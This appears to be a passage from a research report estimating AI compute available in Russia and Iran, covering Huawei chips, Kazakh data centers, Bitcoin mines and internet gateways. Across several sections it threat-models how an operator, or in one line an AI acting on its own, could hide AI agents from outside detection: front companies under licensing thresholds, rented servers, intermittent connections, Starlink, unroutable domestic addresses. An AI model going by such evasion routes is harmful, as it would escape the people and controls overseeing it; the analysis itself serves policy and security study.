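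In May 2026 Gref went to China during a visit by Putin and told Russian state television that Sber hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese processors, but he did not name a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* names Huawei's Ascend 950 family as the most likely candidate. The 950PR is already available and performs between an H100 and an H200 when running models. A version for training, the 950DT, was due in the last quarter of 2026.

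Six months later, a person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they had been inconclusive. There is no public sign of a large order. In its April 2026 methodology, Epoch AI (2026) assigned every Huawei accelerator to Chinese customers because it had no evidence of significant sales abroad. Sber has some Chinese hardware, according to Tom's Hardware, which does not give a quantity.

Sber's main difficulty is that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, but its manufacturer, SMIC, was struggling with defects and needed about eight months to produce each chip. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had ordered $5.6 billion worth, and Alibaba and Tencent were also waiting.

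Sber would need only a small share, though. One percent of the planned output is 7,500 chips, nearly as many as Russia got from Shreya. If Beijing wanted to help Moscow, it could give Sber priority with little harm to China's own AI industry. It apparently had not done so by November, which suggests that Beijing puts the needs of Chinese companies ahead of its friendship with Moscow, or that Chinese suppliers fear further American penalties. Dobrynin reported in early 2025 that companies in China and India were wary of Russian deals for that reason.

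Russia cannot make replacement chips itself. In January 2026 Sber bought 41.9% of Element, which produces about half of the country's microelectronics, for 27 billion rubles ($356 million). Element mainly makes chips for weapons and industry. Russia aims to reach 65-nanometer production by 2030, which Tom's Hardware puts about 25 years behind the leading edge. The nanometer number labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same area.

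Russian companies have designed modern processors called Elbrus and Baikal and planned to have TSMC make them in Taiwan, but TSMC refused because of the sanctions. Both are general-purpose processors, so they would not have replaced Nvidia's accelerators even if TSMC had made them.

### Kazakhstan as a host

Russian companies could also use accelerators abroad. After Ukrainian drones attacked sites in Russia, Putin recently signed a decree that allows companies to use foreign data centers with the security services' permission. Sber and Yandex have not said publicly whether they will move anything.

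Kazakhstan is an obvious candidate because it has a long border with Russia, remains on good terms with the West, and has many Russian companies working there without restrictions. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev came to Sber's conference in November with a large delegation and told Putin that Russian companies could count on "comprehensive assistance". Gref occasionally visits Astana to discuss AI with Tokayev, according to Коммерсантъ's *«Ъ» узнал о консультациях Грефа и Токаева по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). After the Moscow trip, Kazakh government agencies received instructions to work actively with Sber, according to ПРАЙМ's *Казахстан будет работать со Сбербанком по вопросам цифровизации и ИИ* (2026). None of these reports mentions a deal for computing power.

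Kazakhstan already has modern accelerators. Its state IT company owns Alem.Cloud, which ranked 104th in the world in June 2026, three places below Chervonenkis. TOP500 does not list the number of chips, but it does count processor cores and the computing units inside each accelerator. A server like Alem.Cloud's has 96 processor cores and eight H200s with 132 units each, or 1,152 in all:

66,816 ÷ 1,152 = 58 servers, or 464 H200s

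At the measured rate, they could run about 650 agents.

A much larger cluster may follow. In October 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Astana, and the Kazakh financial group Freedom Holding announced that it was ordering up to 300 servers with B300 chips for the first part of a planned $2 billion AI center. At 384 sessions per server, 300 servers could run about 115,000 agents, many times more than all the accelerators counted in Russia could run.

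There is no evidence that Freedom Holding intends to rent to Russians. Its Russian-born head, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut business ties with Russia. The company's shares trade in New York, so it has a lot to lose from breaking American rules. Sber would be an especially risky customer because the US imposed full blocking sanctions on the bank in 2022.

A smaller Russian customer might be harder to stop. Twenty-five B300 servers, with 200 chips, are roughly at the American licensing threshold for remote access. They could run about 9,600 agents, more than Shreya's 1,111 servers could. A Russian company that rented slightly fewer servers would stay below the threshold, and one that used a Kazakh front company might not be counted toward it.

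Chips could also cross the border in trucks. Dobrynin mentions Kazakhstan as a source of gray imports, but says it is slow and could not supply large quantities. The new orders would put far more hardware in Kazakhstan, although Nvidia and Freedom Holding could easily notice missing B300 servers.

Moving abroad would give Russian companies some protection from Ukrainian drones but expose them to other pressure. The US could threaten the data center's owner with sanctions, Nvidia could withhold parts and support, and the Kazakh government could cut off a customer. Russia's security services have reason to worry about all three, which may explain why companies need their permission.

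### Weak at the frontier, able to run copies

Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, argues that Russia's political system is a deeper problem than its hardware. In Kiselev's view, innovators need secure property, independent courts and political competition, and the Russian elite will not allow these because they would threaten its position. GigaChat has therefore remained a niche product, mainly for the domestic market and especially the state.

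Nebius is good evidence for this argument. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, set up the company in the Netherlands, and it has since signed a multibillion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with AI computing. Its first supercomputer is in a former Yandex data center near Helsinki and ranked 39th in the world in June 2025, forty places above Chervonenkis. Volozh could get far better hardware outside Russia than Yandex could get at home. Sanctions explain part of that difference, but Kiselev adds that no global company would want Russian state agencies to have access to its data.

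The chip counts are further evidence that Russia is not a serious competitor in frontier training. A single shipment from Huawei or a reseller would not change that.

Running a model that someone else trained is much easier than training one. Three of Shreya's 1,111 servers could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, and about 180, a sixth of the shipment, could run a thousand agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

An operator could rent this hardware instead of owning it. Selectel rents out H100s and H200s and has a catalog that lets customers start large language models without complicated programming. At $3 an hour per chip, eight H200s cost about $17,500 a month, and Gigant's average of $28,000 for GPU infrastructure suggests that a typical Russian customer rents roughly one server. A small criminal group could afford that, and its order would resemble those of many other customers.

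Being far behind in training therefore harms Russia less than one would expect from the gap in chips. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing their weights, a Russian operator can use models that are only months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

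## Cryptocurrency mining in Iran and Russia

Bitcoin mines in Iran and Russia use far more electricity than all the AI accelerators that outsiders have counted there. The mining machines cannot run AI models, but the mines are evidence of how much computing hardware a sanctioned country can import and how large a site it can build and keep powered.

### Why a mining chip cannot run a model

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next batch of transactions to a public ledger. A mining machine combines a short summary of the batch with a trial number and runs them through SHA-256, a formula that turns any data into a 256-bit number called a hash. If the hash is below a target, the miner earns new bitcoins. Otherwise the machine changes the trial number and tries again. The number of tries per second is the hash rate.

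The formula never changes, so manufacturers build its steps directly into the chip. A mining chip consists of many copies of one circuit that shifts, combines and adds 32-bit numbers. It cannot load a different program, has no circuits for multiplying large grids of numbers, and has almost no memory to hold a model's weights.

However, the graphics cards that miners used for Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, can run small AI models. Ethereum stopped relying on mining in September 2022. One Iranian miner told CoinDesk about selling off a warehouse stock of graphics cards after an arrest in 2018, though CoinDesk could not verify the story. Bitcoin's hash rate does not indicate how many such cards a country has.

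The site around the chips is easier to reuse. The most valuable part is the grid connection, since finding a 60 MW site in Russia can take up to three years. An AI operator could also keep the building, the transformers, and the electricians and technicians. Many mines cool their machines by blowing outside air over them. This might work for H100 servers in a cold climate if the operator added filters, but GB300 racks need liquid cooling. Most mines also lack backup power, because a miner who loses electricity for an hour loses only an hour's income. Mining also doesn't require the fast internal network that connects AI accelerators.

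Mining companies elsewhere are already switching to AI computing. According to Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, publicly traded miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, and several are selling bitcoins to pay for accelerators. An Iranian or Russian miner could also sell bitcoins but could not order the accelerators from Nvidia.

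### From hash rate to electricity

The electricity a mine uses is its hash rate multiplied by the energy each try takes. Miners measure hash rate in terahashes (TH, a trillion tries) or exahashes (EH, a million terahashes) per second. For machines that use 30 joules per terahash:

1 EH/s = 1,000,000 TH/s

1,000,000 TH/s × 30 J/TH = 30,000,000 J/s = 30 MW

An AI server with eight H100s or H200s draws about 10 kW, or 12 kW with cooling. The power used to mine at 1 EH/s could therefore run about 2,500 of these servers, which would hold 20,000 accelerators. At the rate Artificial Analysis measured for H200s, those accelerators could run about 28,000 agents.

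The efficiency of the mining machines is the least certain number. Philpot puts modern machines at 14–17 joules per terahash and older ones at 25 or more. The table uses a range of 15 to 30, except for BitRiver, a Russian mining company whose power use is public.

| Mining capacity | Hash rate | Power | Eight-chip AI servers it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, mid-2026 | 162 EH/s | 2,430–4,860 MW | 203,000–405,000 |
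| Iran, before the strikes of February 2026 | 9 EH/s | 135–270 MW | 11,000–22,500 |
| Iran, mid-2026 | 2 EH/s | 30–60 MW | 2,500–5,000 |
| BitRiver, 2025 | Not needed | 533 MW | 44,000 |

The hash rates come from Philpot, who works for Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. The update does not explain how it divides the world total among countries.

Filling even the lowest number of servers in the Russian row would take 1.6 million accelerators, more than a tenth of the world's stock in early 2026. They would cost about $53 billion. Filling the lowest number for Iran after the strikes would cost $650 million at normal prices, compared with the $115 million the government had earmarked for AI.

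### Licensed and illegal mining in Iran

Sanctions make Iran's oil and gas hard to export. Iran can use them to generate electricity for mining bitcoins, then use the bitcoins to pay for imports without going through a bank. The government recognized mining as an industry in 2019. Licensed miners had to identify themselves, pay a higher electricity price and sell their bitcoins to the central bank, according to Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency.

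Even with these rules, electricity was cheap enough to attract foreign miners. A Chinese miner named Liu Feng moved 3,000 machines to Iran in 2019 to use power at $0.006 per kilowatt-hour, or about 43 cents a day for a 3 kW machine. Turkish and Ukrainian companies came too.

The higher price for licensed miners was a good reason not to get a license. By May 2021, 85% of mining was unlicensed, according to Fortune (2021), and the government was using spies to find machines in homes and mosques. (Mosques get free electricity.)

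Iranian officials blamed miners for the blackouts of January 2021. They closed 1,620 unregistered farms and seized 45,000 machines. But miners used only 2% of the country's electricity, by the government's own figure. The blogger Ziya Sadr also pointed out to CoinDesk that the blackouts continued after the raids. Iran later temporarily banned Bitcoin mining. The power company Tavanir eventually counted 5,380 illegal farms and 216,758 seized machines, according to Forkast.

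### The Rafsanjan mine

The best-known Iranian mine is in a special economic zone at Rafsanjan, in the southeast. An adviser to President Hassan Rouhani opened it in 2019 as a "data center", and the local governor called it the biggest in the Middle East, according to Iran International's *Bitcoin Mining In Iran Profitable Only For Chinese, Says Insider*. Reports of a huge new data center in Iran may therefore describe a cryptocurrency mine.

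Iranian miners told CoinDesk that the investor was a Chinese company called RHY. Reports of the mine's size differ. Iran's Blockchain Association put the mine's consumption at 175 MW, and IranWire reported the same figure from the electricity company. An Iranian journalist counted about 10,000 machines, which would use only about 30 MW at 3 kW each. An electricity bill for one month showed a little under 60 MW. The bill is the best of these sources, although the mine may not have run at full capacity that month.

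Sixty megawatts could supply 5,000 AI servers, about 34 times the high estimate for Iran.

Although the mine was licensed, the authorities shut it down on 14 January 2021 to save power. Three months later, as the mine prepared to restart, the local member of parliament was still arguing that the Chinese investment "should not be lost". A military AI project would presumably get better treatment, but a commercial one might not.

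### The Revolutionary Guards

Several reports connect Iranian mining to the armed forces, particularly the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which has large business interests. The journalist who counted the machines at Rafsanjan wrote that the Chinese ran the mine with "a military organization", but did not name it. A founder of Lubian, another Chinese mining business, boasted in 2020 that the company had good relations with "even the army in Iran" and its own channels for clearing customs.

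The US Treasury and Israel have targeted bitcoin wallets that they link to the Revolutionary Guards, and Naharnet (2024) took this as a sign that the Guards may mine bitcoin. This is weak evidence, because the Guards could have bought the bitcoin or received it from others. Middle East Forum's *How Iran's Cryptocurrency Gamble Empowers the Revolutionary Guards and Drains the State* alleges that in 2021 the Guards used armed force to stop the energy ministry from closing an illegal mine. The forum is an American advocacy group hostile to the Iranian government, so this claim needs independent confirmation.

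The Guards are probably involved, but the scale of their involvement is unknown. The forum also reports that a 2022 law lets military institutions set up their own electricity connections. If so, a military AI site could use such a connection to stay out of ordinary utility records.

### How much Iran mines

Elliptic estimated that Iran did about 4.5% of the world's Bitcoin mining (Robinson, 2021, *How Iran Uses Bitcoin Mining to Evade Sanctions*). It based this on data the University of Cambridge collected from miners up to April 2020 and a statement by Iran's state power company that miners were using up to 600 MW. At May 2021 prices, that much mining would have earned close to $1 billion a year.

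Philpot's latest estimate of Iran's hashrate is about 2 EH/s, or 0.2% of the world total, down from about 9 EH/s before the United States and Israel struck Iranian military and energy sites in late February 2026. Philpot attributes the fall to the damaged grid and emergency power cuts, and expects a recovery to depend on repairs.

Other figures are much higher. According to CoinGeek, a Tehran power official counted 427,000 machines, 95% of them illegal, using more than 1,400 MW. Writing for WIRED in March 2026, Al Jouaid estimated 700,000 machines and 2,000 MW. If 1,400 MW produced 9 EH/s, the machines would use 156 joules per terahash, about ten times as much as modern ones.

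The official's figure fits better with the highest estimate of Iran's share in early 2026. Yellow's *Iran's Bitcoin Mining Share Is Shrinking* gives that estimate as 5%, or about 50 EH/s, which would have needed 1,500 MW at 30 joules per terahash. Surveys could easily miss many illegal miners, who have good reason to disguise their location. But the world's hash rate barely changed when the war started, and the loss of most of 50 EH/s should have been noticeable. Power officials also benefit from blaming miners for blackouts. The lower estimate is more plausible, though day-to-day hash rates are too noisy to be sure.

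Illegal mining continued after the war. According to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026), the deputy energy minister said in June 2026 that there were plans to find and close more mining sites, and that the authorities routinely paid for tips. On 2 December, when gas for power stations was running short, parliament approved an article that would make unauthorized miners pay two to four times the value of the energy they used. ПРАЙМ reported that they would also lose their equipment, and that repeat offenders could go to prison.

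Iran's long campaign against illegal miners is evidence of how well a state can find computers on its territory. The authorities have electricity records, police and paid informants, yet thousands of farms went undetected for long enough to fill with machines. A 100 kW room of accelerators uses as much power as 33 mining machines, so an AI operator could probably also hide from the Iranian government for some time, although accelerators would be much harder to replace after a raid.

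### Russia's larger industry

Russia had 17.2% of the world's hash rate in mid-2026, according to Philpot, second only to the United States with 36.7%. Russia's hash rate had fallen by about 5% in a quarter, slightly less than the worldwide decline. The price of bitcoin had roughly halved since October 2025, and miners everywhere were switching off older machines.

A Russian law that took effect in November 2024 legalized cryptocurrency mining and requires mining companies to register with the state. Within months the government began banning mining in regions short of electricity, although the country as a whole has a large power surplus. The bans covered parts of Siberia, where cheap hydroelectric power had attracted miners, and the North Caucasus, where illegal mining was common.

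### BitRiver

BitRiver, founded in 2017, became Russia's largest mining company by hosting customers' machines in its own data centers. In April 2022 the US sanctioned BitRiver's Swiss holding company and ten Russian subsidiaries, the first US sanctions on a mining company. The US Treasury argued that Russian miners were vulnerable to sanctions because they relied on imported equipment and on payments in ordinary currency.

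BitRiver kept operating on a large scale despite the sanctions. In 2025 it ran more than 175,000 machines in 15 data centers, used 533 MW and had revenue of over $133 million, according to DL News.

BitRiver's collapse began with a dispute inside Russia. A subsidiary of the energy and metals group En+ had paid more than 700 million rubles in advance for mining equipment and said the equipment never arrived. In January 2026 a court placed Fox Group, which owns 98% of BitRiver's management company, under insolvency supervision, according to TheEnergyMag's *BitRiver Insolvency Looms as Bitcoin Miner Founder Placed Under House Arrest* (2026). BitRiver's founder, Igor Runets, maintained that the equipment had been delivered, Coinlive reported.

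By then about 80% of BitRiver's top managers had left, according to ForkLog. Government restrictions had taken sites in Irkutsk and Buryatia offline, and the authorities had closed a 40 MW site in Ingushetia, according to Crypto News Navigator. Electricity suppliers were also suing over unpaid bills.

Runets was placed under house arrest on 31 January, accused of hiding money from the tax authorities. In July prosecutors also charged him with fraud of about 1 billion rubles over the En+ equipment, and a court moved him into custody, according to BFM.ru's *Основателю BitRiver Игорю Рунцу предъявили обвинение в мошенничестве на 1 млрд рублей* (2026).

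In November the Russian bank PSB asked a court to declare Runets bankrupt over a debt of 773 million rubles (about $9.4 million). Some of the group's companies were under court supervision by then, according to Коммерсантъ's *ПСБ подал заявление о банкротстве основателя BitRiver Игоря Рунца* (2026). Runets had guaranteed a loan to Bitriver-B, according to ПРАЙМ's *Банк ПСБ подал заявление о банкротстве основателя BitRiver Игоря Рунца* (2026). The US sanctioned Bitriver-B and other subsidiaries in 2022, which may have limited Bitriver-B's choice of lenders. Judging by the public record, though, the main causes of the collapse were debts, criminal charges and power restrictions.

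BitRiver's 15 sites averaged about 36 MW each. One site could power all 20,400 H100-equivalents in the high estimate for Russia, which would need about 31 MW with cooling. All 15 could power about 355,000 accelerators, more than twice as many as repeating the Grok 4 training run would take. But the servers would cost about $11.5 billion, 87 times BitRiver's revenue in 2025.

### Do the mines show that chips get through?

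The scale on which mining machines were smuggled into Iran shows that the country can also bring in a few hundred AI servers. Tavanir seized 216,758 mining machines. If they weighed 10 kg each, they came to almost 2,200 tonnes, the weight of nearly 17,000 eight-chip AI servers, and those were only the machines that inspectors found. For years Iran had no legal procedure for importing the machines, so many owners had to get them past Iranian customs as well as foreign sanctions.

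But transport is rarely the main obstacle to buying accelerators. Mining machines are easier to buy because Chinese companies make most of them and sell them freely, and the American controls on AI chips do not target them. They typically cost a few thousand dollars each. At $2,000 for a 3 kW machine, filling a megawatt of capacity costs about $670,000, while filling it with AI servers costs more than $21 million before any smuggler's markup.

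Used mining machines are also easy to find. Philpot estimated in the spring of 2026 that 252 EH/s of older equipment was idle worldwide, which would be about 2.5 million machines at 100 TH/s each. There is no comparable surplus of H100s. A miner can also buy machines in small lots, mix models and ignore a few breakdowns, because each machine works alone. The accelerators that run a large model have to work together, and the buyer needs matching parts to replace those that fail.

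Mining is therefore weak evidence of how many accelerators Iran or Russia can get. It is much better evidence about power and buildings, especially in Russia, where companies have run hundreds of megawatts of computing at remote sites for years. Iran has built large mining sites too, but it has had to switch them off when homes and factories needed the electricity.

If a large shipment of accelerators reached Russia, the owner might be able to install them in an idle mine within months, instead of waiting years for a new grid connection. Running copies of a model there would be fairly simple, since each server can work almost independently. Training a frontier model would require rebuilding most of the site around a new internal network and a power supply that continues during regional electricity shortages.

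## The routes that connect Iran and Russia to the internet

Iran and Russia have far more internet connections to the outside world than North Korea. Nearly all of Iran's foreign traffic passes through one state company, which cut off most of the population for 87 days in 2026. Russia has thousands of networks and many carriers with their own links abroad, so its government filters traffic inside those networks instead of at a single point.

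### Iran's two gateways

The vast majority of Iran's foreign traffic goes through a gateway run by the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), part of the communications ministry. The other gateway belongs to IPM, the Tehran research institute that rents out gaming cards for computing. IPM set up the country's first internet connection in the 1990s and mainly serves universities. According to *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026), its link is technically independent of TIC's but has never been free of state censorship.

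Overland fiber connects Iran to neighbors such as Turkey, Azerbaijan and Armenia. The Europe-Persia Express Gateway runs from Frankfurt through Russia, Azerbaijan and Iran to Oman. On the southern coast, the FALCON and Gulf Bridge International seabed cables connect Iran to Arab states across the Persian Gulf. TIC's foreign carriers include Russia's state company Rostelecom, Gulf Bridge International and Delta Telecom of Azerbaijan.

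Iran can lose several of these carriers and stay connected. Whisper Security, a company that tracks internet infrastructure, counted 38 foreign carriers before the shutdown of January 2026 and 44 after it, even though nine providers had disappeared. It also reported that Delta Telecom's traffic had risen by 92%, but that figure appears to be based on a count of BGP paths, which do not show how much data a link carries.

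Iran probably cut its own connection to Rostelecom, although Whisper Security describes the loss as an ally cutting Iran off. Madory found that at 19:00 UTC on 8 January, TIC disconnected from Rostelecom, Gulf Bridge International and all the networks with which it exchanged traffic free of charge. So many foreign companies are unlikely to have dropped Iran at the same moment. Rostelecom was carrying Iranian traffic again within about two weeks.

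### How Iran closes the gate

In November 2019, Iran cut itself off from the global internet, partly by withdrawing BGP routes. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) report in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* that about 440 address blocks disappeared from the global routing table. Foreign networks could then find a path to only 55% of Iran's registered blocks, down from 85%.

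In 2026 that share hardly changed. TIC kept announcing its main routes but discarded the packets at the border. A router in Lisbon would still have found a path to Tehran, and the packets would have vanished when they got there. (TIC did withdraw its routes for IPv6, the newer address system, but those carry less than 1% of Iran's traffic.)

The newer method keeps the routes in place, so TIC can let through packets for an approved person or server and discard the rest. This is called whitelisting. Egypt instead withdrew its routes in January 2011, which made the whole country unreachable.

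To find out who controlled access, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka sent test messages from five cities, including Istanbul and New York, to one address in each of 4,417 Iranian blocks of internet addresses. In April 2026 about 97% of the blocks gave no reply. A single address that doesn't reply is weak evidence, because it may be unused or behind a firewall. But when the government restored access on 26 May, around 430 blocks changed their response within 18 hours, and the tests from all five cities showed the same blocks changing. Independent internet companies would be unlikely to restore access in such a coordinated way, so this is strong evidence of central control.

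### The National Information Network

Iran's National Information Network (NIN) keeps domestic services running when the country's international connections are shut off. Madory helped map the network in 2012, when it was in its early stages. Iranian networks were exchanging traffic for addresses that begin with 10, a range set aside for private use. The public internet does not route these addresses, so nobody abroad can send a packet directly to them.

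A model on one of these addresses could serve users all over the country without appearing in a scan run from abroad, as could a model on North Korea's Kwangmyong.

The network is not always available, though. In January 2026 the authorities shut it down along with mobile phones and landlines, according to *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) by Filterwatch, a US-based digital rights project focused on Iran. In June a power failure at a TIC data center took two domestic messaging services offline. A server running an AI model would keep working through a network shutdown, though its users might have to go to the building to use it. A power failure would stop the server unless it had its own generator.

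### Three shutdowns in a year

The table compares the three most recent national shutdowns.

| Shutdown | Length | Foreign traffic at its lowest | Domestic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About two weeks, with the worst lasting about one | Down about 90% | Selected services kept running |
| January 2026 | 10 days, then about a week of unstable access | Almost zero | Closed at first |
| 28 February to 26 May 2026 | 87 days | Under 1% of normal | Kept running |

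Iran's government presented the first shutdown, during the war with Israel, as a defense against cyberattacks. The second came during mass protests. Traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC on 8 January and had nearly stopped by 18:45.

When access returned in late January, traffic was only about 25% of its earlier level. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) lists the foreign services that the authorities had reportedly approved, including Google, ChatGPT and the programmers' site GitHub. The government therefore apparently considered a foreign AI system useful enough to allow while it blocked WhatsApp.

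The third shutdown began within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes. Most traffic stopped at 07:06 UTC on 28 February, and more went at 11:47, according to Madory (2026), in *Internet and Airstrikes*. The domestic network stayed up this time, as Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports. (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 days because the scans they used recorded the full collapse on 1 March.)

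### Who stayed online

Officials, state media figures and government allies kept unfiltered access through "white SIM cards". In early March a government spokesperson said this access was for people who could "carry the voice of the government further". Mobile operators later began selling "Internet Pro" to a limited group of customers. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) found that approved traffic was still growing 48 days into the shutdown and was far above the January low.

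Some servers stayed online too. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka looked for machines visible on at least 12 of 14 days during the most severe part of the wartime shutdown. The mobile operator MCCI had about 2,500 of them and the hosting company HostIran had 1,228. All the observed routes to both companies ran through the Iranian gateways. This is good evidence that the government can keep servers in a commercial data center reachable from abroad while disconnecting nearly everyone else.

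ArvanCloud, the cloud company under US sanctions, also seemed to survive, but for a different reason. It announces the same addresses from several countries, so each visitor goes to a nearby copy. About 98% of the observed paths to it never passed through Iran. An Iranian AI service that used foreign copies could stay online through a shutdown, but foreign police could reach those copies.

An organization can also disconnect itself from the internet. From 11 January, the state-owned Pars Oil and Gas Company withdrew its routes at about five every evening and restored them at eight the next morning. An AI operator could similarly connect for only an hour a day to collect information and send results, which would give foreign hackers less time to get in.

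### Access since May

The reopening on 26 May was partial. Cloudflare (2026), an American company that carries traffic for many websites, reported that traffic that day peaked at 40% of its highest level earlier in the year. Two weeks later it peaked at about 60% of its level before the January shutdown and then stopped recovering, according to Kentik data in Filterwatch's *From Partial Internet Restoration to Tighter Control Over Data Centers* (2026).

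Data centers had not regained their earlier foreign access by the end of June. The authorities were requiring identity checks for stable connections, and they planned to record who bought each server, which services the buyer used and at which addresses. Filterwatch expects them to use these records to find VPN servers. The records would also make it harder for a criminal, or an AI acting on its own, to rent an Iranian server under a false name.

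Evidence from later in the year is less exact and partly contradictory. In August, users complained to Iran International that the internet had slowed again, and one wrote that only Internet Pro customers could connect, at ten times the cost (reposted by Gooya News, 2026). In September, the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az (2026) reported that access had returned to its level before the latest restrictions. It also quoted Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, as saying that filtering weakened the state's security by driving people to VPNs.

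Lawmakers nevertheless received a draft bill to tighten censorship, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*. Novak's *Iran's Internet* (2026), published on an opposition site on 1 December, still described a restricted internet that was becoming more expensive. Most Iranians are probably online again, with heavy filtering and a connection that the government can cut within hours.

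### Machines that do not exist

The shutdowns also made scans for computers in Iran easy to misread. Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, saw about 935,000 machines in Iran before January and 3.34 million in June. The University of Tehran seemed to go from 55 machines to about 21,000.

Most of the apparent new machines did not exist. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka sent a standard query to all 256 addresses in each of 20 affected blocks. At four of their five test locations, they received replies from about 93% of the addresses, and every reply consisted of the same 46 bytes. Replies came even from addresses that cannot belong to a single device. The researchers concluded that equipment at Iran's international gateway was generating the replies.

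The false replies were most noticeable on university networks, where most of Iran's known accelerators are. An analyst looking for a new AI cluster could easily mistake them for signs of a large hardware purchase. In April, IPinfo (2026) found that some Iranian networks were responding more than before the war, while the largest provider had fallen to 0.3% of its earlier level. The false replies may explain part of this result.

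### Starlink

Satellite internet bypasses TIC. A Starlink dish sends data to a SpaceX satellite, which passes it to a ground station in another country. Starlink has accepted connections from Iran since the 2022 protests, although it has no telecom license or permission to use radio frequencies there.

Iran has tried to stop Starlink by law, diplomacy and jamming. A recent law treats using Starlink as espionage, which carries the death penalty. Iran has also complained to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio frequencies. In November 2025 one of the agency's boards urged Norway, which shares responsibility with the US for Starlink's registration, to have the terminals in Iran switched off. The board cannot enforce its decisions, and the service continued. *Iran's War on Starlink Has Entered a New Phase* (Hakamian, 2026), published on an opposition group's site,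 reports that Iran summoned Norway's ambassador over the dispute on 4 October 2026. Jamming has worked in some urban areas.

The US government smuggled thousands of Starlink terminals into Iran, and the Iranian authorities have seized some of them. In late November the Washington Post reported that Iranian forces had used Starlink in attacks on American troops. SpaceX called this "patently false", and the newspaper stood by its report. Iran's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the report, but called the seized equipment "lawful spoils", according to Al-Monitor's *Iran calls seized Starlink gear 'lawful spoils'* (2026).

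A Starlink terminal can typically upload at 10 Mbit/s or more, about ten times what a thousand AI agents writing text need. SpaceX can switch off a terminal once it knows which one to target. But a dish connected to an AI server would look much like one that an Iranian family uses to avoid censorship, and the US government would be reluctant to cut off all the terminals it had smuggled into Iran.

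### Russia's many borders

Russia has land borders with 14 countries, and fiber crosses most of those borders. The main western routes run through Finland and the Baltic states toward Stockholm and Frankfurt. Others go south to Kazakhstan and the Caucasus or east to China and Mongolia, and seabed cables connect the Pacific coast to Japan. The largest carriers are Rostelecom, TransTelekom, MTS, MegaFon and VimpelCom. Rostelecom is state-controlled, but no single company dominates Russia's international links as TIC does Iran's.

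The number of Russian networks with their own foreign links is uncertain. Public BGP collectors miss many private connections, and a network registered in Russia may connect to foreign networks in Frankfurt. Anyone trying to disconnect the country would first have to find these links.

Cogent and Lumen, two American companies among the world's largest internet carriers, stopped serving Russian customers in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Those customers lost some capacity, but they had other providers and Russia stayed online.

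After leaving Russia, Cogent also continued to carry traffic that came through the country. In March 2025 its network still had a route to North Korea through TransTelekom, probably because another carrier had passed it on. To isolate Russia, the large carriers would have to reject Russian routes from everyone, including their Chinese and Kazakh partners. That would cut off ordinary Russians from foreign news and leave Kazakhstan, which depends heavily on routes through Russia, with much poorer connections.

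### Russian filters and approved sites

A 2019 law requires Russian internet companies to install state filtering equipment, which the regulator Roskomnadzor controls remotely. The equipment uses deep packet inspection, which examines the contents and pattern of traffic as well as its address. It can block one app or slow one kind of traffic without affecting the rest. A Russian supplier, Protei, has reportedly helped Iran with similar technology (Global Voices, *Iran's digital prison was built with the help of Russians*, 2026).

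Since 2025 the Russian authorities have also shut down mobile internet over large areas, often citing Ukrainian drones. The VPN provider Amnezia recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026, according to *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026). Some lasted a few hours and others two or three days. CNews reported that mobile traffic fell by as much as 40% in some regions in the first half of the year.

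During these shutdowns, phones can still open sites on a government "white list". When the authorities restricted mobile internet in central Moscow from 27 to 29 October, voice calls and Wi-Fi were also supposed to keep working, according to *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (Antoniuk, 2026). By 12 November the list had more than 900 services, including Yandex's. Shadayev, the digital development minister, said the list was close to mobile operators' technical limit, Коммерсантъ reported.

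Most servers use wired connections, which the shutdowns have usually spared. Amnezia expects the restrictions to spread to fixed lines, but there is little evidence for this so far. Amnezia cites simultaneous shutdowns at several operators, but a single order to all of them would produce the same pattern. On 23 November people in Moscow and St. Petersburg reported trouble with home internet as well as mobile service, but the cause was unknown, according to Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026).

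### Running an AI system behind these borders

An internet shutdown in Iran would do little to stop a government AI system from acting abroad, because the government decides which connections stay open. If Iran's normal foreign traffic were only 1 terabit a second, the 1% that remained during the war would be 10 gigabits a second, or 10,000 times what a thousand AI agents need to send text.

Foreigners might struggle to identify the system's traffic even when little other traffic was crossing the border. From 13 January, Madory saw traffic to TIC's own network rise and fall with the time of day, which is unusual for a network that normally passes data on to others. TIC was probably relaying this traffic for approved users. If so, a foreign victim of an attack would see a TIC address and could not easily tell which building the attack came from.

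Outsiders who wanted to disconnect the system would have few people to pressure. TIC answers to the government, which would be protecting the system. The foreign carriers are easier to approach, but there are about 40 of them, and some are in countries unlikely to help Washington. Disconnection is also a weak threat to a government that has imposed it on its own people for 87 days, even though its communications minister acknowledged that about 10 million Iranians depend on the digital economy.

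Russia's many routes to the internet make it difficult to cut off an operator by pressuring its carrier, because the operator could buy transit from another. Pressure on the individual data center or its owner would be more precise, but it would require the cooperation of the Russian authorities or leverage over the owner.

Even if Iran and Russia were completely cut off from the global internet, their computing hardware would keep running, and an AI model could work on the domestic network for months without new information from abroad.

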